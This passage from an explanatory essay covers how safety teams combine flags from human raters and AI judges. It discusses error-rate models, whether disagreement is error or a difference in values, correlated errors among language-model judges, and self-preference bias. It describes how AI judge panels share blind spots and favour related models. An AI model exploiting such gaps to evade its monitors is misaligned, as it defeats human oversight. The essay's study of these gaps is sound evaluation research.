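Without known answers, the team needs at least three raters. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, show this by counting unknowns. With R raters, there are 2R error rates to estimate, plus the share of unsafe items. The data are the frequencies of the 2^R possible patterns of flags, of which 2^R − 1 are free because the total is known. Two raters give five unknowns but only three free frequencies. Three raters give seven of each, which is just enough, and a fourth provides spare frequencies to test the model.

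Three raters may still need a great many items. Walter and Irwig analyse chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining around the lungs:

| Reader | X-rays flagged | Hit rate (standard error) | False-flag rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 76.5% (11.2) | 1.1% (0.4) |
| 2 | 116 | 64.4% (17.1) | 3.5% (0.5) |
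| 3 | 85 | 74.9% (11.9) | 1.0% (0.3) |

Reader 2 flagged about a third more X-rays than either colleague. Reader 2's higher false-flag rate is well established, but the hit rates are so uncertain that reader 2 could be the best or the worst of the three at finding real cases. They are uncertain because a hit rate depends only on the men who had the condition, an estimated 5.4% of the total, or about 91 men. Even if those men had been identified, the standard errors of the hit rates would have been about 5 percentage points. Because they weren't, the errors were roughly three times as large.

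The correction would not have changed any labels here. With these rates and the 5.4%, the formula implies that a man probably has the condition if at least two readers flagged him and probably doesn't if only one did, so it selects the same men as the Hamming consensus set.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem, because the squared error of an estimated rate is at best inversely proportional to the number of items in the class it concerns. If one item in twenty is unsafe, it takes ten times as many items to learn the hit rates as precisely as when half are unsafe. A model with one accuracy figure per rater needs fewer items and doesn't have this problem with rare classes, but it can't treat R5's flags and silences differently.

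Very low false-flag rates can be just as troublesome. The earlier calculation assumed a rate of 0.5% for R5, and the password stays on the list only if that rate is below about 1.0%. Among a thousand safe items, these two rates would produce about five and ten false flags, and chance alone can easily move such counts by two or three. R5's flag could decide the result, but few teams would have the data to justify the assumed rate.

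Finer rating scales require more data. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene method estimates 20 rates for each rater. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, argues that a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each rate, and proposes a model with five numbers per rater. Four are thresholds that describe how leniently the rater uses the scale, and the fifth is reliability, which measures how strongly the rater's scores follow the quality of the item. On three benchmarks, this model's scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other methods tested. With yes-or-no flags, both models need two numbers per rater, so Ahn's is no smaller. But a team that asks for grades of severity instead of flags could use the thresholds to distinguish leniency from poor judgement.

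### Stable answers that are wrong

More rounds of calculation don't guarantee a better answer. Allouche and colleagues prove that their algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a list that is better only than its near neighbours. In the running example, with no limit on the list's length and no prior preference between safe and unsafe, the algorithm stays at {1,2} if it starts there. It estimates R5's hit rate as zero, which would mean that R5's flag proves the password is safe. If the algorithm starts from {8}, it also stays there, but estimates that R5 is perfect. The flags are about three times as probable under the second solution, but this is little reason to believe it, because the algorithm is fitting ten rates to only eight behaviours.

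Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause some of this trouble, as perfect scores did for log-odds weights, so Gao and Zhou keep every estimate slightly above 0 and below 1. In the example, the team could add one imaginary flag and one imaginary silence to each rater's record on unsafe items and to their record on safe items. Starting from {1,2}, both of R4's rates would then be 75% and both of R5's would be 25%. The algorithm would treat both R4, who flagged almost everything, and R5, the specialist who flagged one thing, as guessers, and the list would still be {1,2}.

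The method also can't determine from the flags alone which group of items is unsafe. Swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe", along with each rater's two rates, leaves the probability of the flags unchanged. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that the raters are right more than half the time on average. This assumption is reasonable for identifying bird species, but riskier for a new kind of attack that most reviewers mistake for normal behaviour.

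The model can also give specialists too little weight. Gao and Zhou describe two groups of raters, each right 80% of the time on one type of item and guessing on the other. Suppose each group has 11 raters, and only 100 of 10,000 items are of the second type. Raters in the second group are then right on about 50.3% of all items, so the model (in its version with one accuracy figure per rater) gives them almost no weight. The 11 raters who are guessing therefore decide the 100 rare items, and they are right half the time. A plain majority of all 22 raters would be right on 93% of those items.

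The model still has higher total accuracy, because it is right on 98.8% of the common items and the majority is right on only 93%. If the rare items are password leaks, a team that compared the methods by total accuracy would choose the model, which is useless for finding leaks. Using two rates per rater wouldn't solve this, as Gao and Zhou point out, because the team would also have to work out which raters are experts on what.

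Raters who make the same mistakes look too accurate in these estimates, as they do with proximity weights. Walter and Irwig note that this could explain the X-ray results, if readers 1 and 3 made the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the Dawid–Skene method helped little with a panel of nine AI judges that made similar errors. Together with accuracy weights, it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

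Another possible explanation that Walter and Irwig give for reader 2's extra flags is that reader 2 applied different criteria for what counts as thickening. The model can't represent this because it assumes that every item has one right answer. It would assign a higher false-flag rate to a reviewer who deliberately holds an AI system to a stricter standard than her colleagues do.

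## Whether disagreement about safety is error or a difference in values

A strict reviewer's extra flags are mistakes only if there is a right answer about which behaviours are unsafe. This is the first point on which the four positions differ. Weighting by expertise and correcting for how much each rater flags both treat raters as imperfect judges of the same thing, so a rater who often disagrees with the others is probably less accurate. Minority vetoes make most sense if raters want different things from an AI system. Defenders of the Hamming consensus set can accept either view, using the likelihood argument if disagreement is error and the fairness argument if it reflects different values.

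*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in the training of language models. Common training methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth. If people really want different things, training combines their preferences, and the choice of formula determines whose values prevail.

Whether a disagreement about safety is an error or a difference in values probably depends on the item. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from those with one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, to those where people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Sorting images falls in between, because the guidelines can be clear but still leave some doubtful cases.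 The items on the form in the running example cover most of this scale, from the copied password to swearing, so raters can disagree for either reason.

### Forty flags out of a hundred

Suppose 100 raters judge whether an AI system may repeat a slur when quoting someone, and 40 of them flag it. One explanation is that the behaviour is safe and each rater is right 60% of the time. If safe and unsafe behaviours are equally common, the odds that this one is unsafe are then 1.5^(40−60), or about 1 in 3,300. Another explanation is that 40% of people object to the behaviour and none of the raters has made a mistake.

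Both explanations predict 40 flags, so the count can't distinguish them. They differ in what they predict about individual raters:

| | One standard, 60% accuracy | Two standards, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flags from 100 raters | 40 | 40 |
| Raters who give the same answer when asked again | 52% | 100% |
| Raters who flag both of two similar behaviours | 16% | 40% |
| Raters who flag exactly one of the two | 48% | 0% |

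The 52% is the chance that both answers are flags, 0.4², plus the chance that neither is, 0.6². A team can use the last three rows only if it records who flagged what. The Hamming consensus set depends only on how many raters flagged each behaviour, so it is the same under both explanations.

The choice matters more for methods that estimate error rates. Suppose a reviewer judges 20 items that the majority considers safe, and flags the eight that involve swearing or slurs. If the team adds one imaginary item that she flagged and one that she didn't, her false-flag rate is 9/22, or 41%. With a hit rate of 90%, her flag on a password leak then adds 0.79 to the log-odds that the leak is unsafe. If the team leaves out the eight items about language, her false-flag rate is 1/14, or 7%, and the same flag adds 2.53. Counting her views on swearing as errors therefore removes most of her influence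 over password leaks, where nobody has questioned her judgement.

### The DICES ratings

Most of the evidence about safety ratings comes from a dataset designed to study this kind of disagreement, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Its more closely studied part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. 123 US raters, varied in age, gender and ethnicity, each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe.

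The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still often disagreed. About 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The majority of the crowd disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. On 30%, about 105 conversations, the expert called the reply unsafe and the crowd called it safe. On the other 4%, the crowd called the reply unsafe and the expert called it safe. The crowd may have missed the unsafe replies, or it may have had a looser standard than the experts, whose job included writing the rules for raters. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating and poor task design.

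Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried this with the same ratings in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They used a computer to find simple rules that predicted each rater's flags, such as "the chatbot changes the subject after a false claim", and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had misread the task and flagged conversations because the user was offensive, even when the chatbot answered safely. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.

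Ratings also differed by age and education. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters called it unsafe, while those with no more than a high-school education called it safe.

Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training for misread tasks, clearer wording for unclear policies and deliberation for conflicting values. They admit that unclear policies and conflicting values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Their rules are only approximate, predicting 71% to 83% of the labels from five AI raters on one dataset. Their examples of misreading and unclear policy all involve raters stricter than the experts, so they can't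 explain why the crowd was more lenient on 30% of the conversations.

### Does disagreement follow demographic groups?

If disagreement reflects values, one might expect people with similar backgrounds to agree. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested something close to this by having GPT-4 rate the 350 conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.61 with the share of raters who flagged each conversation. When they reduced its ratings to safe or unsafe, the correlation was 0.59, higher than for about four-fifths of individual raters.

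The study then measured the correlation between each rater's scores and GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters. Within the ten groups defined by race and gender, it ranged from 0.075 for Latina women to 0.132 for Asian men. People in the same group often differed as much as people in the whole pool, so race and gender are weak predictors of how closely a rater will agree with GPT-4. But the dataset was too small to detect moderate differences between groups, so the study doesn't show that all groups agree with GPT-4 equally well.

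GPT-4 and the crowd disagreed mostly about advice and bias. GPT-4 accepted 27 replies that most raters flagged, and 17 of these were harmless-looking answers to requests for medical, legal, financial or personal advice. It flagged 21 replies that most raters accepted, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased statement or failed to condemn one. These disagreements look more like a different policy on advice and bias than careless mistakes, which would probably be scattered across topics. An error-rate model would still count them as GPT-4's misses and false flags.

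A newer study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), collected much more information about its raters, including their moral values and experience of online abuse. Its 100 raters scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and many of the prompts were deliberately chosen to be borderline. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. For example, people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Most of the variation remained unexplained. It could come from carelessness or from personal standards that no questionnaire about age, politics and moral values captures.

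Knowing which posts raters disagree about also doesn't settle whether they made errors or hold different values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed about 48.7% of 15,383 posts. In a separate test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts divided annotators only between "hate speech" and "offensive". This fits the paper's view that people draw the line between labels in different places, but a careless rater would also make most of her mistakes near that line. Many of these disputes would disappear if annotators only had to decide whether a post was unsafe, since someone who chose either label would probably flag it.

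### Choosing raters who notice more

Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, used the DICES ratings to simulate a way of finding problems that concern minorities with fewer ratings. In each simulation, they used all the ratings for 50 conversations to find which demographic group flagged each type of harm most often. They then assigned five raters to each of the other 300 conversations, including at least three from the group that had most often flagged its type of harm. For comparison, they also chose five raters at random from the same varied pool.

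Over 1,000 simulations, the targeted panels found 83.0% of the unsafe conversations, compared with 79.5% for random panels. The share of flagged conversations that were actually unsafe was almost the same, at 96.3% for targeted panels and 96.5% for random ones. In a set of 300, the targeted panels would find about ten more unsafe conversations and raise one more false alarm. The procedure needed about 7,500 ratings instead of 42,000.

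However, the simulation counted a conversation as "really unsafe" if at least 10% of all the raters had flagged it, which was true of 92% of the conversations. Flags assigned at random would have been right 92% of the time. The definition also assumes that a minority's flags are correct, so the simulation can't show whether they are. A team that thinks some of those flags are mistakes would count more false alarms. Each panel flagged a conversation if any of its five raters did. Under a majority rule, three raters from the same group could decide the label.

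### What people wrote about images

Written comments can give reasons for a rating that a flag does not record. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, shown alongside their prompts. Each person rated about 50 images and could explain the ratings in comments. The researchers analysed the resulting 5,372 comments. A third of the raters wrote none and 90 people wrote more than 20 each, so the comments represent some raters much better than others.

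In many comments, raters judged something other than the safety of the image. Some took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed such a face as a technical flaw. Others commented on the prompt, though they had been instructed to concentrate on the image. A team could reduce such disagreements by asking about image quality and the prompt separately.

Other comments expressed moral views, and those that mentioned care for others or disgust at something impure were associated with higher harm ratings and slightly more disagreement. One prompt contained a racial slur, and every Black rater called the image safe while every other rater called it unsafe. A majority vote would have labelled the image unsafe, overruling the people the slur was about. Minority protection usually means letting a few people add an item to the list, but here the minority wanted to keep an item off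 it.

The wording of the question mattered too. White raters scored the images at 0.70 out of 4 when asked how harmful they found them, and at 1.04 when asked how harmful others would find them. For Black raters, the scores were 1.09 and 1.23. If a form asks only whether an image is harmful, two people could disagree because one is answering for herself and the other for the public.

Wang and colleagues conclude that guidelines influence which images people flag as well as the reasons they give. The comments make this plausible, but the study didn't compare different guidelines, so it can't show how large the effect is.

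### Tests that help to tell them apart

A team can estimate how much disagreement is error by having raters judge some items again a few weeks later, without telling them that the items are repeated. Suppose each rater departs from her own settled judgement 5% of the time, at random. She will then give the same answer twice on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, and two raters with identical standards will agree with each other equally often. If they agree on only 70%, random error can't explain all the disagreement, and their settled judgements must differ on about a quarter of the items.

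A rater can give the same answer every time and still be mistaken, for example because she thinks she is supposed to judge the user's message or because she doesn't recognise a password. So although a low repeat rate is good evidence of error, a high one rules out only random error.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) couldn't run this test in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* because their three psychiatrists rated each response only once. But one psychiatrist seemed to apply a settled standard, giving 92% of the responses 2 out of 5 for boundaries and disclaimers. In an interview, this psychiatrist said a high score required the AI model to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the model to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. Repeating the task would probably have produced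 the same disagreement.

If disagreement falls sharply after the team clarifies the instructions, much of it came from confusion about the task. If it persists and the raters can restate the definition correctly, they more likely have different standards. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and 90 minutes of joint training, yet only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the responses. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

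Agreement can also be misleading. Kraus and Kroll say that researchers at UCLA defined violence on television so precisely that their raters agreed, but the definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If a safety team defines every slur as unsafe, its raters will probably also agree about quotations that contain slurs. That agreement would show only that they can follow the rule, which they could do even if they thought it was wrong.

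Adding context and letting raters discuss a case can help separate errors from differences in values. In a discussion, a rater may realise that she overlooked the password and correct her answer. If everyone understands the case and they still disagree, a difference in values is more likely. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested both remedies on ratings of toxic online comments. For the tenth of comments that individual raters found most ambiguous, extra context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. For the tenth with the most disagreement between raters, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by only 11.2%. Adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because raters who understood a comment better saw more clearly that they objected to different things.

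Discussion can also produce agreement by wearing people down. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussions would measure conformity instead of independent judgement. A team can reduce this risk by recording private answers before and after the discussion and asking anyone who changed their mind what new fact or argument persuaded them.

The team can check whether disagreement follows group or expertise. If security specialists flag a leaked password and other reviewers don't, the specialists probably noticed something the others missed. The team can test this by showing the others the password. If they then agree, the disagreement was about a fact. If specialists disagree with one another, as the psychiatrists did, expertise alone won't settle the question.

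A difference between demographic groups is harder to interpret because it may reflect values, knowledge or both. People who have often been insulted, for example, can recognise an insult that others miss. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that raters with relevant experience are rare on ordinary crowdwork platforms, so the majority will outvote them. The lack of a group difference doesn't prove that disagreement is random, because people of the same age, race and gender can firmly hold different standards.

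### Publishing the distribution of flags

If some disagreement is legitimate, a team could publish how many raters flagged each item instead of a single combined list. A majority label treats an item that 51% of raters flagged the same as one that 99% flagged. Movva and colleagues instead used the share of people who objected, which let them test whether GPT-4's ratings rose with it. The DICES ratings were released so that others could combine them in different ways.

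A distribution of ratings is a poor estimate of public opinion unless there are many raters. If 40% of five randomly chosen raters flag an item, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 104 raters. The totals also don't show who objected or why. In the running example, the hidden failed test, the drug dose and the slur each have two flags out of five, but each was flagged by a different pair of raters. Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their approach before they start and publishing the ratings under each approach. A company running a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits that service.

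The standard reply is that someone still has to decide whether a filter blocks a response or a model passes a safety test. Parrish and colleagues, who favour varied panels, accept that a platform may want to enforce a single definition of safety. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, needed one label per item, so its final labelling round used the majority label from three workers. In the 4.2% of cases where all three disagreed, a senior researcher chose the label.

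Publishing the distribution therefore leaves the decision to whoever uses the data. In the running example, a user who blocks everything that at least 20% of raters flagged would block all eight behaviours. A 40% threshold would block {1,2,3,4,5}, a majority threshold would block {1,2}, and an 80% threshold would block only deleting files. The advantage is that users can see which decision they are making and can set different thresholds for a children's tutor and a research tool. But the choice still isn't neutral, and a user who doesn't want to think about it will probably take the majority.

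A team can publish both the distribution and a list, and treat disputed items differently in practice. Jafari and colleagues suggest that when raters disagree strongly, a system should act more cautiously or send the case to a person. The psychiatrists in their study disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about most other topics, so many of the most urgent cases would go to human reviewers. Those reviewers may disagree for the same reasons the psychiatrists did, and they would have less time to decide.

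## Whether raters make their mistakes independently

Sending disputed items to a person works only if the raters disagree about the items they get wrong. If they all make the same mistake, the item looks settled and nobody reviews it. The likelihood arguments for the Hamming consensus set and for log-odds weights multiply the raters' probabilities together, which is correct only if the raters make their mistakes independently and so share them no more often than chance would produce.

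If a rater is right 80% of the time, her flag multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by four. Five independent flags like hers multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. But if the other four raters only repeat her answers, the five flags contain no more information than hers alone, so they should still multiply the odds by only four. A majority vote counts her opinion five times. Log-odds weights don't correct this, because each copy is as accurate as the original and gets the same weight.

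### The effective number of raters

If n raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent raters they are worth:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

To find ρ, a team needs reference items. It marks each of a rater's answers 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then averages the correlations between all pairs of raters. The result is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the raters are wrong about exactly the same items.

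The formula compares variances. If v is the variance of a single rater's errors, the share of n independent raters who are wrong about an item has a variance of v/n. A correlation of ρ between raters' errors raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters that would give the same variance.

Five judges with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 · 0.5) = 1.67 independent ones. Ten are equivalent to 1.82, and a hundred to 1.98. The result stays below 1/ρ = 2 however many judges the team adds.

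How often the majority is right also depends on where the shared errors fall. Every judge in this table is right 80% of the time, and ρ is 0.5 in both of the correlated cases:

| Pattern of errors | Majority of five is right | Majority of very many is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.2% | 100% |
| On half the items, all judges give one shared answer; on the rest they err independently | 87.1% | 90% |
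| On a third of the items, each judge errs 60% of the time; on the rest nobody errs | 77.2% | 66.7% |

In the last case, five judges do worse than one. Each judge is more likely to be wrong than right about the hard items, so adding judges makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Copies of one model

Hamming distance treats a duplicate as a new rater. If R4 in the running example is an AI model, the team can enlarge the panel cheaply by running R4 again. Suppose it returns the same seven flags every time:

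| R4's share of the panel | Hamming consensus set | Distance from R4's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | {1,2} | 5 |
| 3 of 7 | {1,2,3,4,5} | 2 |
| 5 of 9 | {1,2,3,4,5,6,7} | 0 |

With three votes out of seven, R4 needs only one other rater's flag to put a behaviour on the list. With five out of nine, R4 can do so alone. Extra copies of R5 would instead shorten the list, and two are enough to remove lying about deleted files, which leaves {1}.

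Judges built on related models tend to make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still did better than any of its members alone, but adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel helped little compared with adding a new family.

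### Errors that AI judges share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often chose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, which had 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

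These percentages are not values of ρ. Two raters who are both wrong about a yes-or-no flag always give the same wrong answer, so the relevant figure for a safety list is how often they are wrong about the same items.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. This overlap grew as models became more capable. They also had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers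 from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen 41%. A safety team whose judge is related to the model under test may therefore miss failures that the two share.

Two studies from 2026 calculated the effective number directly. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and mostly decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on similar tasks and on 1,000 online comments that might be toxic.

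| Study | Task | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 9 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better of two responses | 9 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Relations between sentences | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Toxic comments | 32 | 1.7 |

More than tripling the number of judges made no visible difference. On one of Kohli's datasets, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

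The answer key in that test was the majority label of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

The toxicity result is the closest to safety work, and it is also relevant to publishing the distribution of flags. Using the share of the 32 judges who called a comment toxic to estimate the share of people who would call it toxic was about as accurate as asking one or two people at random.

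On safety data, voting helps, but less than it would if errors were independent. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models judge items from six safety datasets. Individual models wrongly flagged 36.4% of the harmless items on average, and a majority of the six wrongly flagged 21.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have wrongly flagged only 8.6%. Hu and Qu also found that a misleading context shared by all the judges can remove the benefit of a panel altogether.

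Many of the models in these studies are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but both 2025 studies found that errors became more alike as models improved, so the remaining mistakes may be just as correlated.

### Three judges that rarely agreed

If shared errors are the problem, a panel that often disagrees may look safer. The three AI judges in *Safety Direction Adapter*, unanimous on only 22.4% of 275,966 outputs, came from three developers. The table gives the change in the safety score of each group of patched models, in percentage points, under the majority labels and under each judge's labels alone:

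| Models patched | Majority | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

For the Qwen3-1.7B models, the majority labels show an improvement, but two of the three judges' own labels show that the patch made the models less safe. The single-judge figures for the two smallest groups leave out three models in total, which may account for part of the difference. *Safety Direction Adapter* treats the size of the gains as only a rough guide, but for three of the four groups, whether the patch made the models safer or less safe depends on which judge's labels are used.

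This disagreement doesn't show that the judges' errors were independent. Some of it probably came from unusable answers. In a sample of 240 outputs from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 35 had only one valid label, which then became the "majority". An outside AI judge also rechecked some of the labels. On HarmBench it agreed with 90.5% of the unanimous labels and 71.1% of the split ones, as one would hope. But on requests for help with cyberattacks, it agreed with only 11 of 28 unanimous labels (39%), compared with 53% of the split ones. That sample is small, and the outside judge may have been wrong. Nobody labelled any of the outputs by hand, so there is no way to tell.

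### What agreement can show

Judges can disagree often and still share a blind spot. In an invented example, three judges review 100 responses, ten of which contain a leaked password that no judge recognises. The other 90 are safe, but each judge wrongly flags 30% of them at random. Any two judges agree on only about 62% of the responses. Their average error correlation is about 0.19, so the three are worth about 2.2 independent judges, which seems fairly good. But their disagreement comes entirely from the random false flags. A majority vote reduces these from 27 per judge to about 19, and still misses all ten leaks.

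High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On the dataset where Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models rate suicide risk in Chinese group chats, and kept a label only if at least two-thirds of the weighted vote supported it. That left 7,148 of 11,189 conversations. Models from similar families tended to agree, but agreement across families was also above chance. The researchers take this as a sign that no single family dominated the labels, which seems fair. This agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, since models from different families also share errors.

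A team also can't find ρ by correlating the labels themselves, because raters who are all correct give correlated labels too. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 judges and concludes that such panels are equivalent to at most 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. These limits are probably too low for the same reason.

### Choosing a better panel

The usual advice is to pick judges from different developers, but this has had mixed results. It helped in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, and the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

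Even judges of different kinds may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper type of judge called a decision model. On the 92 items from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, that the decision model got wrong, three language models made the same mistake 55.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 27.5%.

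A team with reference items can choose judges by their measured errors rather than by who developed them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases they found a panel that was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and clearly more diverse. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gain in accuracy is small, but it suggests that a mediocre judge with unusual errors can help a panel more than an excellent judge that makes the same errors as the rest.

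Counting related judges as one is the right remedy for exact copies. If the team gives R4 and its duplicates a single vote, the list goes back to {1,2}. Related judges that aren't copies still add some information. Two with an error correlation of 0.53 are worth 1.3 independent judges, so one vote for the pair discards some information and two votes overcount it. More elaborate weights are risky. Kohli's weights, chosen to minimise correlated errors, closed 20.6% of the gap to independent voting on one task but did worse than a plain majority on another.

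The balance between model families on a panel can change the results. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families each favoured responses from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel from equal representation of the families altered the results of 18.5% of the comparisons between two responses. A team testing one company's model should therefore be wary of a panel with several judges from that company.

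Adding human raters to a panel of AI judges is promising but largely untested, and Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would do better than AI judges alone. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges were worth. This comparison is biased towards people, because the answer key was the majority of human labels and drawing labels at random hides the habits of individual annotators.

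Suppose the errors of any two AI judges have a correlation of 0.5, and those of any pair that includes a person have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula, three AI judges and two people are then worth 2.7 independent raters, compared with 1.7 for five AI judges. However, the three AI judges can still outvote both people whenever the judges agree, so a plain majority may waste much of what the people contribute. The team could give the AI judges one joint vote, which would let the two people overrule them.

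All these remedies depend on knowing where the judges fail, which requires items that somebody else has labelled. Kim and colleagues recommend using such items to check each judge separately for each model it evaluates. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges with three human annotators on 80 samples, each scored on 20 safety principles. The judges agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. That is reassuring, but the 20 scores for each sample are far from independent, so the check provides less evidence than 1,600 independent scores would.

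In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilised after about 200 items. Those judges were wrong about a third of the time, and a team with more accurate judges would need more items to see enough errors. The sample should include items on which the judges were unanimous, since a check limited to disputed items can't find the mistakes they all share. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels that check facts without consulting sources. When the risk is high that the judges have all missed the same false claim, it sends their approval to a separate check against evidence.

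## Whether a missed danger and a false alarm count the same

Checking the judges' approvals against evidence takes time and is worthwhile only if missing an unsafe behaviour is worse than flagging a harmless one. Hamming distance treats these two errors as equally bad. It also counts every item separately, even if two items describe the same behaviour or one follows from another. A team that rejects either assumption can still use the method with some changes.

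### Disagreements with raters

Suppose that omitting a behaviour costs b for each rater who flagged it, and listing a behaviour costs a for each rater who did not. If f of the n raters flagged an item, leaving it off costs bf and listing it costs a(n − f). Listing is therefore cheaper when

f/n > a/(a + b)

Equal weights give a threshold of one half, which is the majority rule. If an omission counts three times as much as an unwanted listing, the threshold is one quarter. In the running example, 40% of the raters flagged each of the hidden failed test, the drug dose and the slur, so the list becomes {1,2,3,4,5}. The three behaviours left off were each flagged by only 20%. If an omission counts more than four times as much, the threshold falls below 20%, so one flag is enough and all eight behaviours go on the list.

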